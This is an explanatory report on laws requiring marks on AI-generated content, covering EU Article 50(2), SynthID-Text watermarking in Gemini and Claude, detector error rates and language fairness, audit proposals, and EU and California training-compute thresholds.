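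These qualities can conflict. Fábrega and colleagues observe that the most robust visible watermark would cover the whole picture and make it useless. Many hidden watermarks need a secret key for detection, so sharing the key to make them interoperable could also help forgers. Reliability itself involves a trade-off, because a detector set to miss fewer synthetic pictures will usually flag more genuine ones. Souverain describes balancing these errors as a moral choice.

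The article exempts systems that assist with standard editing, systems that do not substantially change the material a user supplies, and uses that the law authorises for dealing with crime. A spelling correction would probably be exempt, but a newly written paragraph would not. A company can still mark more than it has to. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's text watermark also marks text that its Claude model has only proofread.

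### What "technically feasible" does

Providers must ensure that their marking has the four qualities only "as far as this is technically feasible". They can take into account the limitations of each type of content, the cost, and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Souverain compared the main families of text watermark and found that none yet had all four qualities. Without the qualifier, every company offering a chatbot in Europe might have been in breach as soon as the duty took effect. Companies must instead do the best that is feasible, so the duty becomes stricter as methods improve, without any change to the law.

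The qualifier appears in the sentence about the four qualities but not in the preceding sentence, which requires marks on outputs. Read strictly, that earlier sentence requires a mark even on a chatbot's one-word answer, which has almost no room for one. A court would probably read the two sentences together, but the wording does not settle the question.

Schmitt and colleagues also complain that the Act does not make clear who determines feasibility, by what standard, or at what stage in a system's life. In practice the provider judges first, and it has the best information and a reason to set a low standard. The harmonised standards meant to give the Act's wording a technical meaning were still in preparation when Schmitt and colleagues wrote.

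The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, makes the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company. The office also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most of the rest, and the EU's courts have final authority to interpret the article.

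What counts as "feasible" depends partly on how much a company should have to spend to keep unmarked fakes out of circulation, even though it sounds like a question for engineers. The displacement objection is about this kind of choice. It has less force here than it had against Google's changes to ad blockers, because a public authority can review the companies' judgments of what is feasible, and the Commission can impose common rules if it finds the Code of Practice inadequate.

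### The Code of Practice and the two deadlines

The Commission published the final Code on 10 June 2026 and called it voluntary in its announcement, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). According to Verfassungsblog (2026), a site for legal scholarship, independent academic experts produced the Code with more than 100 participants from industry, universities and civil society.

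Companies that sign the Code's provider section agree to make their marks as hard to remove as they can and to offer a detection tool whose results ordinary people can understand, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026). They also agree to test their marks and detectors against the Code before a system goes on the market, keep a record of how they comply, and cooperate with the authorities. The commitment to offer a detector fills one of the gaps in the article. A draft of the Code had acknowledged that no single marking technique is enough and called for combining several.

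The Digital Omnibus, dated 8 July 2026, states that codes like this one "do not grant a presumption of conformity", although Verfassungsblog had expected companies that followed the Code to be presumed compliant once the Commission approved it. A signatory could therefore, in principle, follow the Code and still break the law. The European Commission nevertheless advertises the Code, which it and the EU's AI Board assessed as adequate, as a "legally certain pathway". According to its *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they keep to the Code.

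Article 50(2) began to apply on 2 August 2026, less than eight weeks after the final Code appeared. The Digital Omnibus gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply, but newer systems had to mark their output from launch. The stated reason for the extension was to let companies adapt "without disrupting the market". The same amendment delayed the high-risk rules by much longer, on the grounds that standards were late.

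The extension ended on 2 December, so the legal duty took full effect before most people had a good way to use the marks it requires. Jarovsky (2026) set out the penalties that day in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. They can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The same day, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* that big technology companies were having trouble letting people check whether text came from their tools. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked on text watermarking at OpenAI, told Byrne he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detectors.

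### California and China

California's SB 942, passed in 2024, is more specific than the EU rule. It requires AI providers with more than a million monthly users to include a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems make, and to give users the option of adding a visible one. Providers must also offer a public detection tool. Each violation can cost $5,000. The hidden disclosure must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible", a qualifier similar to the one in the EU rule. The law has applied since 2 August 2026. Under a 2025 amendment, large online platforms must, from January 2027, check what people upload for provenance data and show users what they find.

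China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, cover platforms as well as AI services. AI services must put a visible or audible label on content that might mislead people and an implicit label in the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploads for the metadata and label the content accordingly. Article 50 of the EU AI Act covers companies that make or use AI systems, but it does not require a social network to preserve or display another company's mark.

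### What 43 bills and laws asked for

Fábrega and colleagues studied how well proposed laws match what marking technology can do. They searched EU repositories, government agency websites and trackers of American bills for documents published between January 2022 and 3 January 2025, and kept 49. Forty-three were legislative, and seven of these had become law: six American state laws and the EU AI Act. Most of the other 36 had lapsed when a legislative session ended. The remaining six documents were guidance, briefings and the Biden executive order.

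Two researchers first read a sample of 31 documents over six rounds, tagging passages by theme and comparing their tags. They ended up with 56 detailed tags in 13 groups, covering topics such as who must add a mark, how detection works and which technical properties a document mentions. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They then tagged the remaining documents independently.

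Of the 43 bills and laws studied, 26 put the duty to disclose on people who use AI, most often in political advertising, while 14 put it on providers.

- **Coverage.** Every document that put the duty on providers demanded marks on outputs in general. Some outputs have no room for a hidden mark. If a user asks a chatbot for the first sentence of *Moby-Dick*, there is only one right answer, and changing a word to hide a signal would make it wrong.
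- **Detection.** Only two of the 14 mentioned a process for detecting hidden marks. Read literally, the others would accept a watermark that nobody could find.
- **Technical properties.** Ten documents referred to robustness, usually in general terms such as "unable to be easily removed". None mentioned any other technical property, including the false-positive rate, although false positives are how a detector comes to accuse an honest photographer.
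- **Removal.** Seven bills banned the removal of marks. Compressing an image can remove one by accident, and researchers remove marks deliberately to find out how robust they are. Only one of the seven limited the ban to people who meant to conceal that the content came from AI.

California requires the hidden disclosure to include details of the system and the date and time of creation, which causes another problem. Metadata can easily hold this information but is easy to lose, and an invisible watermark, which is harder to lose, may be too small to hold it.

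Some of these mismatches depend on very literal readings, as the researchers acknowledge, and a judge would not accept an undetectable watermark as compliance. Most of the bills also never became law, and an agency or a code can supply details that a statute leaves out, as the European Code did for detection. Still, of the six non-legislative documents, most of those that discussed the technology in any depth, including the NIST guidance and the Parliament's briefings, described its limits in far more detail than the bills did. Governments had published these warnings, but most were left out of the laws. That supports part of the immature-mandate objection, though it does not show that research had prompted anyone to legislate.

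### How images, audio and video lose their marks

The best-known standard for provenance metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Google, OpenAI, Sony and the Associated Press. In outline, an image generator writes a record of which tool made the picture and when. It also computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture, and signs both with a secret key. Another program can later check the signature and recompute the fingerprint. If somebody has edited the picture but kept the old record, the fingerprints will not match.

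This protects the record against forgery but does little to keep it attached to the file, and the record can be lost even when nobody is trying to deceive anyone. Social networks typically shrink and compress an uploaded picture and save the result as a new file, which loses the record unless their engineers have arranged to copy it across. Many sites remove metadata on purpose, because it can reveal where someone took a photograph. Converting a video to another format can also remove the record, and a screenshot leaves it out because it contains only what was on the screen.

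An invisible watermark is part of the picture or sound itself, so it survives the loss of metadata. But according to Schmitt and colleagues, ordinary compression, resizing, cropping and format conversion can all damage watermarks. A mark that survives cropping may not survive compression, and vice versa, so "robust" has no single meaning even for one type of file. A company can combine watermarking with metadata by hiding a short code in the picture that leads to a fuller record in a database.

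The law also has little control over models that anyone can download and modify. Fábrega and colleagues report that every existing watermark for such models is trivial to remove. Someone who wants to deceive can use one of these models, while ordinary customers of the large companies get marked files. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) similarly objects that marking will mostly burden people who use the tools properly.

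That makes a mark a poor proxy for deception. A missing mark does not show that a photograph is genuine. Finding a mark is better evidence, but most watermarks can be forged, so an offensive picture with a company's watermark may not have come from that company. If newspapers or courts treated "no mark found" as "real", the false-precision objection would fully apply. A mark can still help as one clue among several, especially with the many synthetic pictures whose makers never tried to hide their origin.

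Audits suggest that marking was far from universal before the law applied. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, examined widely used image generators and found that only a minority marked their output adequately. As of September 2025, Fábrega and colleagues knew of only three companies that had deployed invisible watermarks (Google, Meta and Amazon), and only Amazon let the public use its detector. Google had also said it would use C2PA metadata to identify AI-generated images in search results, but had given no firm timetable.

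In August 2026, after the California and EU duties had begun, the publication Indicator tested the detection tools of thirteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and concluded that the tools needed improvement. Some of the companies had signed the European Code voluntarily. Others had publicly committed to watermarking only after the laws took effect.

### Whether the duty came too early

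That last observation best supports the defenders' reply that developers had little commercial reason to mark anything until a law made them. A customer who wants a picture for an advertisement gains nothing from a signal that it is synthetic, and may prefer a rival's product without one. OpenAI developed a text watermark but never released it. In a survey that Fábrega and colleagues cite, 30% of ChatGPT users said watermarking would put them off using it. If companies would not have deployed marks voluntarily, waiting for the technology to mature might have meant waiting indefinitely, since methods improve partly through use.

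The commercial explanation is incomplete. OpenAI also worried about false positives, stigma for people who use AI to write in a second language, and how easily people could remove the mark. Critics of the mandate point to some of the same defects. Google, Meta and Amazon had also deployed invisible watermarks before either duty applied, so companies had some incentive to mark, though a weak one. They may have done some of that early work in anticipation of regulation.

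For images, audio and video, the reply seems stronger than the objection. Working tools existed when the duty began, several large companies had already built them into products, and the law gave the others a reason to follow. The marks are fragile, but having them on most commercial output is probably more useful than having none. Much of the remaining weakness arises when content is uploaded and displayed, and Article 50 could have required more of platforms, as China does.

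The objection is much harder to answer for text. Souverain found no method that met the Act's criteria in late 2025, and the public still lacked effective detectors when the extension ended a year later. The feasibility qualifier keeps the law from requiring the impossible by letting a company comply with a mark that is not very effective.

Unlike the American exhaust rules of 1970, Article 50(2) gives inspectors no measurable limits, such as a maximum false-positive rate, and does not list the edits that a mark must survive. The AI Office could itself measure how well marks survive by cropping, compressing and re-uploading a few thousand outputs from each large provider, then running the provider's own detector on them. Without such a test, it will be difficult to contradict a company that describes its marks as the best technically feasible.

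## Text watermarks in Claude and Gemini

Google has watermarked text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024, and in August 2026 Anthropic announced that it would do the same with Claude. Both companies use versions of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in *Nature* and released as open-source code. Outsiders can therefore study the method closely, but they can check much less of what either company runs.

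### How SynthID-Text works

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, a model might give "grey" a 70% chance and "overcast" a 30% chance. SynthID-Text changes only the draw. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe a procedure that comes down to four steps:

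1. The software combines the last four tokens with a secret key to produce a number. The same key and the same four tokens always produce the same number.
2. From that number, it works out several scores for every token in the vocabulary, each either 0 or 1. To anyone without the key, the scores look like coin flips.
3. It draws a set of candidate tokens using the model's own probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times.
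4. The candidates enter a knockout tournament. The software pairs them at random and keeps the one with the higher first score from each pair, breaking ties at random. The next round uses the second score, and so on until a single token remains and goes into the text.

A three-round tournament needs eight candidates. The researchers generally used 30 rounds, which would need more than a billion candidates, so the software can calculate the outcome without drawing them one by one.

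To check a text, a detector with the same key recalculates the scores for every token and averages them. Ordinary text averages about one half because its tokens were chosen without the key. Marked text averages slightly more because tokens with a score of 1 tended to win their matches. The detector then compares the average with a threshold, and whoever sets that threshold decides how many false alarms to accept in return for fewer misses.

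The tournament favours some words over others in any one sentence, but these preferences cancel out on average. In a single round between two candidates, both are "grey" 49% of the time, both are "overcast" 9% of the time, and there is one of each the other 42% of the time. Across many contexts, the scores favour each word equally often, so "grey" wins half of the mixed pairs, or 21%. Adding the 49% gives 70%, the probability that "grey" had at the start.

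Dathathri and colleagues call this property non-distortionary, and it depends on having exactly two candidates in each match. Using more than two makes the watermark stronger but alters the probabilities and somewhat reduces quality. Even the non-distortionary version makes a model's answers to the same question somewhat more alike.

### Why predictable text carries little signal

The tournament has nothing to decide when every candidate is the same token. For a single round, Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, give the chance that the winning token has a score of 1 as

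1/2 + (1 − C)/4

where C is the chance that two independent draws produce the same token. If two words are equally likely, C is one half and the winner has a score of 1 in 62.5% of cases. If one word has a probability of 99%, C is about 0.98 and the figure falls to 50.5%, which is hardly different from a coin flip. More rounds help, but each one uses up some of the available choice, so later rounds add less and less.

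In computer code, the next symbol is often nearly certain because the programming language allows only one correct choice. The next word is similarly predictable in short factual answers and in quotations such as the opening of *Moby-Dick*.

A long essay may carry a clear watermark even if each sentence carries only a weak signal, just as more tosses help to expose a slightly biased coin. Better models may be harder to watermark. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can narrow their choices further.

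### The August 2026 dispute

Anthropic announced its watermark on a support page, which ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) quoted on 11 August. Claude models launched in the European Union on or after 2 August would mark their text from the first day, in every country where Anthropic offers Claude. Users could not turn the mark off. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes the mark as "imperceptible" and denies that it affects the meaning, quality or readability of the text. At first, the company did not explain how the mark worked.

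Writers objected to letting a hidden signal influence wording at all. In Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), the technology writer John Gruber argued that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. He also objected that Anthropic would mark private conversations that only the user would read, and that only Anthropic could check for the mark. 404 Media pointed out that an author may have any number of reasons to prefer "grey" to "overcast". Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned press officers that a release written by a person and only tidied up by Claude could carry an AI signature.

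*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reduces the online argument to four claims: the watermark lowers quality, secretly identifies users, is easy to remove, and is impossible to escape. The last two cannot both be true. The most prominent complaint was that the watermark would damage code. The business press reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions.

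The company explained the method on 14 August. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compared the watermark to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are just as unpredictable to the players, but someone who knows pi can later work out where they came from. On the other objections, the company's answers were:

- **Identity.** Neither the watermark nor its key contains anything about the user, the user's organisation or the conversation.
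- **Proofreading.** The mark attaches only to words that Claude chooses, so a lightly corrected text may carry too little of it to detect.
- **Code.** The watermark does not apply where only one output would be correct, though it can appear in places such as comments.
- **Worldwide use.** Anthropic did not yet have a "durable way" to limit the watermark to one region.

The company also conceded that a detector cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

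Even without a watermark, a language model draws its words at random and often passes over the most likely one. Gruber is therefore mistaken in arguing that a watermark must make text worse by sometimes replacing the model's best word with another. Gruber describes software that favours words on a "green" list over those on a "red" list, but that description fits an older kind of watermark, which does change the probabilities. A writer may reasonably dislike having any word chosen at random, but that objection applies to language models in general.

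Gruber makes a stronger objection to Google's main evidence. Google compared about 20 million Gemini responses with and without the watermark and found that the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, which was not statistically significant. As Gruber observes, few people would give a thumbs-down to an answer because it mentioned bananas instead of pineapple. Dathathri and colleagues partly address this objection with a smaller experiment, in which people compared a small open model's marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side. They showed no significant preference on any of five aspects of quality.

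Anthropic's explanation for marking text worldwide is less convincing. The updated version of *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) reports that OpenAI deployed a text watermark in 2026 only in the EU or for users who opt in. At least one large company has therefore found a way to limit its watermark by region, although this method may not be as durable as Anthropic wanted.

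Anthropic has since extended the watermark to many older models, but warns that some may not carry it reliably in every configuration. By early December 2026, regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, European civil society groups and some businesses with legal duties of their own could apply to use a private preview of its detector. Most people still could not check a text themselves, as Stellman (2026) had pointed out in November in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*.

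### Tests on two open models

Outsiders cannot switch off the watermark in Claude, so they cannot settle the argument about quality by comparing Claude's answers with and without it. In September 2026 Nemecek and colleagues ran this comparison on two models that anyone can download, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They used the public SynthID-Text code in its non-distortionary form.

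Each model answered 500 open-ended questions three times. One answer had the watermark, a second had no watermark but used the same random seed (the number that starts the software's sequence of random choices), and a third, the control, had no watermark and used a different seed. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the researchers wanted to know whether the watermark changed the text more than a change of seed did. They repeated the procedure with 364 programming problems, taking ten attempts at each.

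They measured prose quality partly by perplexity, which is how poorly another language model predicts a text and a rough guide to its fluency. They also had a separate model compare pairs of answers without labels showing which had the watermark. For code, they counted how many programs passed their tests. Before starting, they decided what would count as no real difference: a change in perplexity of at most 5%, a preference rate between 45% and 55%, and a change of at most five percentage points in the share of programs that passed.

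| | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in perplexity with the watermark | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Change in perplexity with a new seed only | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| Preference for the watermarked answer | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Correct programs with the watermark | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Correct programs without it | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Marked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
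| Chance that marked prose outscores unmarked prose | 78% | 82% |
| Chance that marked code outscores unmarked code | 55% | 57% |

The detection rates in the table are measured with the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. In the last two rows, a detector that guessed at random would score 50%.

For prose, the watermark made no more difference than changing the random seed. For code, it had no measurable effect on Gemma but lowered Llama's performance by 3.1 percentage points. The margin of error on the Llama result excludes zero and extends slightly beyond five points, so the experiment does not rule out a loss larger than the researchers had been willing to ignore. The results support users' predictions of damage to code only for Llama, where the measured damage was small.

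Detecting the watermark was the larger problem with code. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without it. Most programs were also short, and on Gemma fewer than 1% reached 200 tokens. The weakness therefore matters more to someone trying to trace a program's origin than to a programmer using the model.

All the prompts in these tests were in English, and the researchers used a model instead of human judges. They also used a simple average as the detector's score, although Google supplies a trained detector that might do better. Claude is a different model, and Anthropic has not disclosed how strongly it applies the watermark, whether it switches the watermark off for very predictable text, or where it sets the detector's threshold. Claude's text could be easier or harder to detect than text from the two test models, because a stronger setting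 would leave a clearer mark but a more capable model might leave a fainter one.

In *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking*, Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested SynthID-Text on three other open models trained to follow instructions. At the same false-positive rate, and with texts of up to 200 tokens, the detector found between 60% and 94% of marked texts, depending on the model. The 39% figure was measured on two models and should not be applied to SynthID-Text in general.

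The same study also casts some doubt on the claim that the watermark does not reduce text quality. On base models, which have not yet been trained to act as chatbots, SynthID-Text was among the two most damaging of six watermarks by every measure of quality. The researchers explain that the non-distortionary guarantee covers the average probability of the next token, so a finite set of texts can still differ measurably. The damage was smaller on models trained to follow instructions, the kind the public uses, but the watermark was also weaker there, which may explain part of the improvement.

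### What a flagged essay proves

Suppose a school runs 10,000 very short essays, each 200 tokens (about 150 words), through a detector that performs as it did in the September tests. A watermarked model wrote 1,000 of them and people wrote the other 9,000.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 390 | 610 | 1,000 |
| Written by people | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |
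| Total | 480 | 9,520 | 10,000 |

The detector flags 390 of the model's 1,000 essays and 90 of the 9,000 essays by people, or 1%. About 81% of the 480 flags are therefore correct, and nearly one in five accused students is innocent.

The proportion depends heavily on how common AI writing is. If the model had written only 100 of the 10,000 essays, the same detector would flag 39 of them and 99 essays written by people. Most of the accused students would then be innocent, although the detector's false-positive rate would still be 1%. The false-precision objection applies here because a teacher who hears of a 1% false-positive rate could easily conclude that a flagged student is 99% likely to have cheated.

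Longer essays would improve the figures, and a school could raise the threshold to require stronger evidence, but the watermark still wouldn't be a test of authorship. The detector estimates whether a particular model chose some of the words, while a school usually wants to know whether a student did the work. A student may have come up with every idea and written most of the sentences before asking Claude to tidy the grammar or translate the text. Anthropic warns that a translation by Claude carries the watermark, because Claude chooses every word of it.

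### Differences between groups and languages

This gap between involvement and authorship probably affects some students more than others. *Who Gets Flagged?* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 research on essays by native and non-native English speakers who had followed the same rules about AI assistance. The non-native speakers' essays carried stronger watermarks because the AI had changed more of their wording. The detector was correctly picking up words the AI had chosen, but a school that treated the result as evidence of cheating would still accuse more non-native speakers for doing something it had permitted.

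Some AI detectors look for writing that seems typical of a machine. These have often misjudged non-native writers because a limited vocabulary looks predictable. A watermark detector instead looks for traces of the watermark's key, so a plain style does not count against the writer in the same way.

The detector may also miss more AI text in some languages than in others. Dathathri and colleagues reported that SynthID-Text performed consistently across languages, but the 2026 audit of eleven languages found large differences on models trained to follow instructions. With Mistral-NeMo, the detector found 90% of marked texts on average but 78% in French, the worst language for that model. The average for Qwen2.5 was 94%, with a low of 79% in Hindi, and the average for Gemma-3 was 60%, with a low of 42% in Vietnamese.

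No language had the worst detection in every case, and for some other watermarks the worst was English. Detection tended to differ by language family, although six of the eight families had only one language in the study. It depended largely on how reliably a model kept to the language of the question and how many plausible words it had to choose from. Text quality never suffered most in English, but it did several times each in Arabic, Hindi, Turkish, Vietnamese and Japanese.

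This evidence does not show how well Claude's or Gemini's watermark works in each language, and by September 2026 no company had published such figures. The main benchmarks for text watermarks use only English, and the independent audit covered only five of the EU's 24 official languages.

One possible remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group of writers, but whoever runs the detector would then need to know which group each writer belongs to. Classifying a school's students by native language before checking their essays would create a privacy problem.

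### Why no watermark can survive every rewrite

Anthropic has acknowledged that light editing will probably leave some of its watermark in place and that a complete rewrite will remove it. Rewriting also weakened the watermark in a small outside trial of SynthID-Text by Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday. The detector recognised four of five original texts and none of the ten rewritten versions. In the same trial, image and video watermarks survived 19 of 20 ordinary alterations.

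The design of SynthID-Text helps explain the difference. Each token's scores depend on the four tokens before it, so changing one word disturbs the evidence from several tokens. Delbianco and colleagues calculate that changing a random share d of the tokens leaves (1 − d)^5 of the evidence intact, or about 59% when one token in ten is changed. The detector cannot identify which parts survived, so in that case it needs nearly three times as much text to reach the same confidence.

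Better engineering can reduce this weakness but cannot remove it. Delbianco and colleagues describe a 2024 proof that no watermark can survive every rewrite that preserves the quality of the text. The proof assumes that someone trying to remove the watermark can judge quality and produce alternative versions. Both assumptions are realistic for text.

The result rules out a text watermark that no one can remove, but, as with pictures, a watermark can still identify text from people who don't try to hide its origin. A law could feasibly require a text watermark to survive a list of specified edits, but not to be impossible to remove.

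### Compliance ritual or auditable compliance

In their September 2026 paper, Nemecek and colleagues warn that text watermarking could become a "compliance ritual", in which companies add marks because the law requires it and nobody can tell whether the marks do any good. In the earlier paper, Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday say this might suit the companies, because announcing a watermark improves their reputation at little cost, whereas a strong mark with an open detector is expensive.

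The September paper compares what the users and Anthropic claimed with what an outsider could check. Anyone can inspect Claude's text for hidden characters, and the inspections so far support Anthropic's denial that there are any. Testing the watermark's effect on quality would require matched answers with and without it, which only Anthropic can supply. The claim about identifying users is even harder to check. The published method stores nothing about the user, but a company could secretly give each customer a different key and later see which key matched a text. An outsider could not distinguish this from the use of a single shared key. Anthropic's denial may well be true, but an auditor would need access to the company's key records to confirm it.

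Nemecek and colleagues therefore want companies to release matched answers, detector scores and the watermark's settings. They argue that publishing the settings would not help people remove the mark, and a company could do all of this on its own. They also call for accredited auditors, a common test procedure, and a shared way to query different companies' detectors, which no single company can create.

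The 2025 paper goes further and proposes a minimum detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, which an accredited laboratory would check. On its draft scorecard, a watermark earns full marks if at least 95% of watermarked texts are detected at a 1% false-positive rate. SynthID-Text fell far below that detection rate on 200-token passages in the September tests. The paper recommends that auditors test under realistic conditions as well as standard ones, citing Volkswagen's diesel engines, which passed laboratory tests for years until independent researchers measured their emissions on the road. To make watermarks harder to forge or remove, the public would get a limited number of queries, while accredited auditors would get more.

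Delbianco and colleagues start from the impossibility result and ask what a company could honestly certify. Before releasing a system, the company would state which kinds of text, lengths, languages and edits its watermark can handle, and with what error rates. The detector would compare a text's score with scores from two sets of examples, one known to be watermarked and one known not to be, and return "watermark supported", "not supported" or "inconclusive". The result would be "inconclusive" if the score fitted both sets or neither. The company would keep checking the detector after release and adjust it when its performance changed.

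This proposal suits text well, because short passages often contain too little evidence for a yes-or-no answer. The European Code of Practice asks companies to watermark text longer than 200 tokens, but in a simulation by Delbianco and colleagues, passages of about that length could be too short for a firm verdict after ordinary editing. Google's published detector already has an "uncertain" result. But the stated error rates hold only if the texts people check resemble those used to calibrate the detector. A company that calibrated its detector on unedited English answers could not promise the same accuracy for a student's corrected essay in Portuguese.

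A certificate also does not set a minimum standard. A company could truthfully certify a watermark that rarely works, and a regulator would still have to decide how well a watermark must work. The pass mark in the 2025 paper would set that minimum, but someone would have to choose the figure and take responsibility for it.

Anthropic's private preview could supply some of the missing evidence in the meantime. Researchers could run the detector on texts they know Claude or people wrote, in several languages and at several lengths, and publish its error rates, if the terms of access allow it. They would still need matched answers from Anthropic to measure the effect on quality.

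## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on the developer of any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train. Unlike the Act's duty to mark AI-generated content, this rule contains a number that an inspector could check. California sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order, which has been revoked. Lawmakers count operations because models that took more computation to train have usually been more capable, and a more capable model can probably do more harm.

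### What the thresholds trigger

The EU AI Act requires every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which also puts it in the Act's "systemic risk" class. This roughly means that it poses a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, rights or society. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must also test such a model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the basic duties, but they lose that exemption above the threshold.

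The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing capacity well in advance, so the European Commission (2025) expects them, in its guidelines, to estimate the total compute before the main training run starts. Further development by the same company counts as part of the same model, so a model can reach the threshold after its release.

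The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists the Commission's powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines, which have the same ceiling as those for unmarked content. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission also uses two less prominent compute thresholds. A model that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute.

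California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. The 2023 federal order used the same compute threshold to decide which developers had to report to the government. Gupta and Reddie (2026) point out in *The LLM Mirage* that the order justified its reporting rule by the danger of weapons and cyberattacks, but based the threshold on an input to training, the amount of compute.

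### How to estimate training compute

For each token in the training data, the software does about two operations per parameter, or learned number, to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. That gives the usual estimate:

C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is under the EU threshold. Training one with 120 billion parameters on the same data takes 1.08 × 10^25, just over the threshold. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those models only that fraction goes into the formula.

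A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the maximum speed of each chip, the share of that speed achieved and the training time. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that speed, would perform 10^25 operations in about 29 days.

According to the trade publication PPC Land, the Commission accepts either method if the result is accurate to within 30%. The table applies that margin to the two models above and to Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens.

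| Parameters | Estimated FLOP | Range with a 30% margin | Position relative to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4.4 × 10^24 to 8.2 × 10^24 | Under |
| 120 billion | 1.08 × 10^25 | 7.6 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 | Uncertain |
| 405 billion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^25 to 4.9 × 10^25 | Over |

With a 30% margin of error, a model whose estimate is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 could be on either side of the threshold. For models trained on 15 trillion tokens, that range covers about 85 billion to 159 billion parameters. The guidelines apply the threshold to the estimate, so a developer who honestly calculates 9 × 10^24 only has to keep monitoring the total, even though the true figure could be 1.17 × 10^25. Once a model is over the threshold, the Commission wants the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, which is more precise than a 30% margin justifies.

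The margin probably matters little in practice. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard kept by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, shows that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, 30% is about two months' growth. Developers can count operations accurately enough for regulators, and the more serious doubts are about what the count indicates.

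Outsiders have a harder time estimating a model's training compute. Epoch AI says its "confident" estimates may be off by a factor of three in either direction, and its "speculative" ones by a factor of thirty. For models near the threshold, the Commission therefore depends on what the developer reports.

### Exceptions above and below the line

The number creates a presumption that a developer can try to rebut. When notifying the Commission, the developer can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, or that the model has them but for some special reason poses no systemic risk. The guidelines put the burden of proof on the developer and suggest evidence to send, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, the model's size and how the developer trained it. Existing or planned safeguards aren't grounds for exemption, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still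 poses risks that someone has to manage. The duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

This right becomes more useful over time because the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the Commission says this level is not fixed. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP might have been among the most advanced in 2023 but would have a good case for exemption now.

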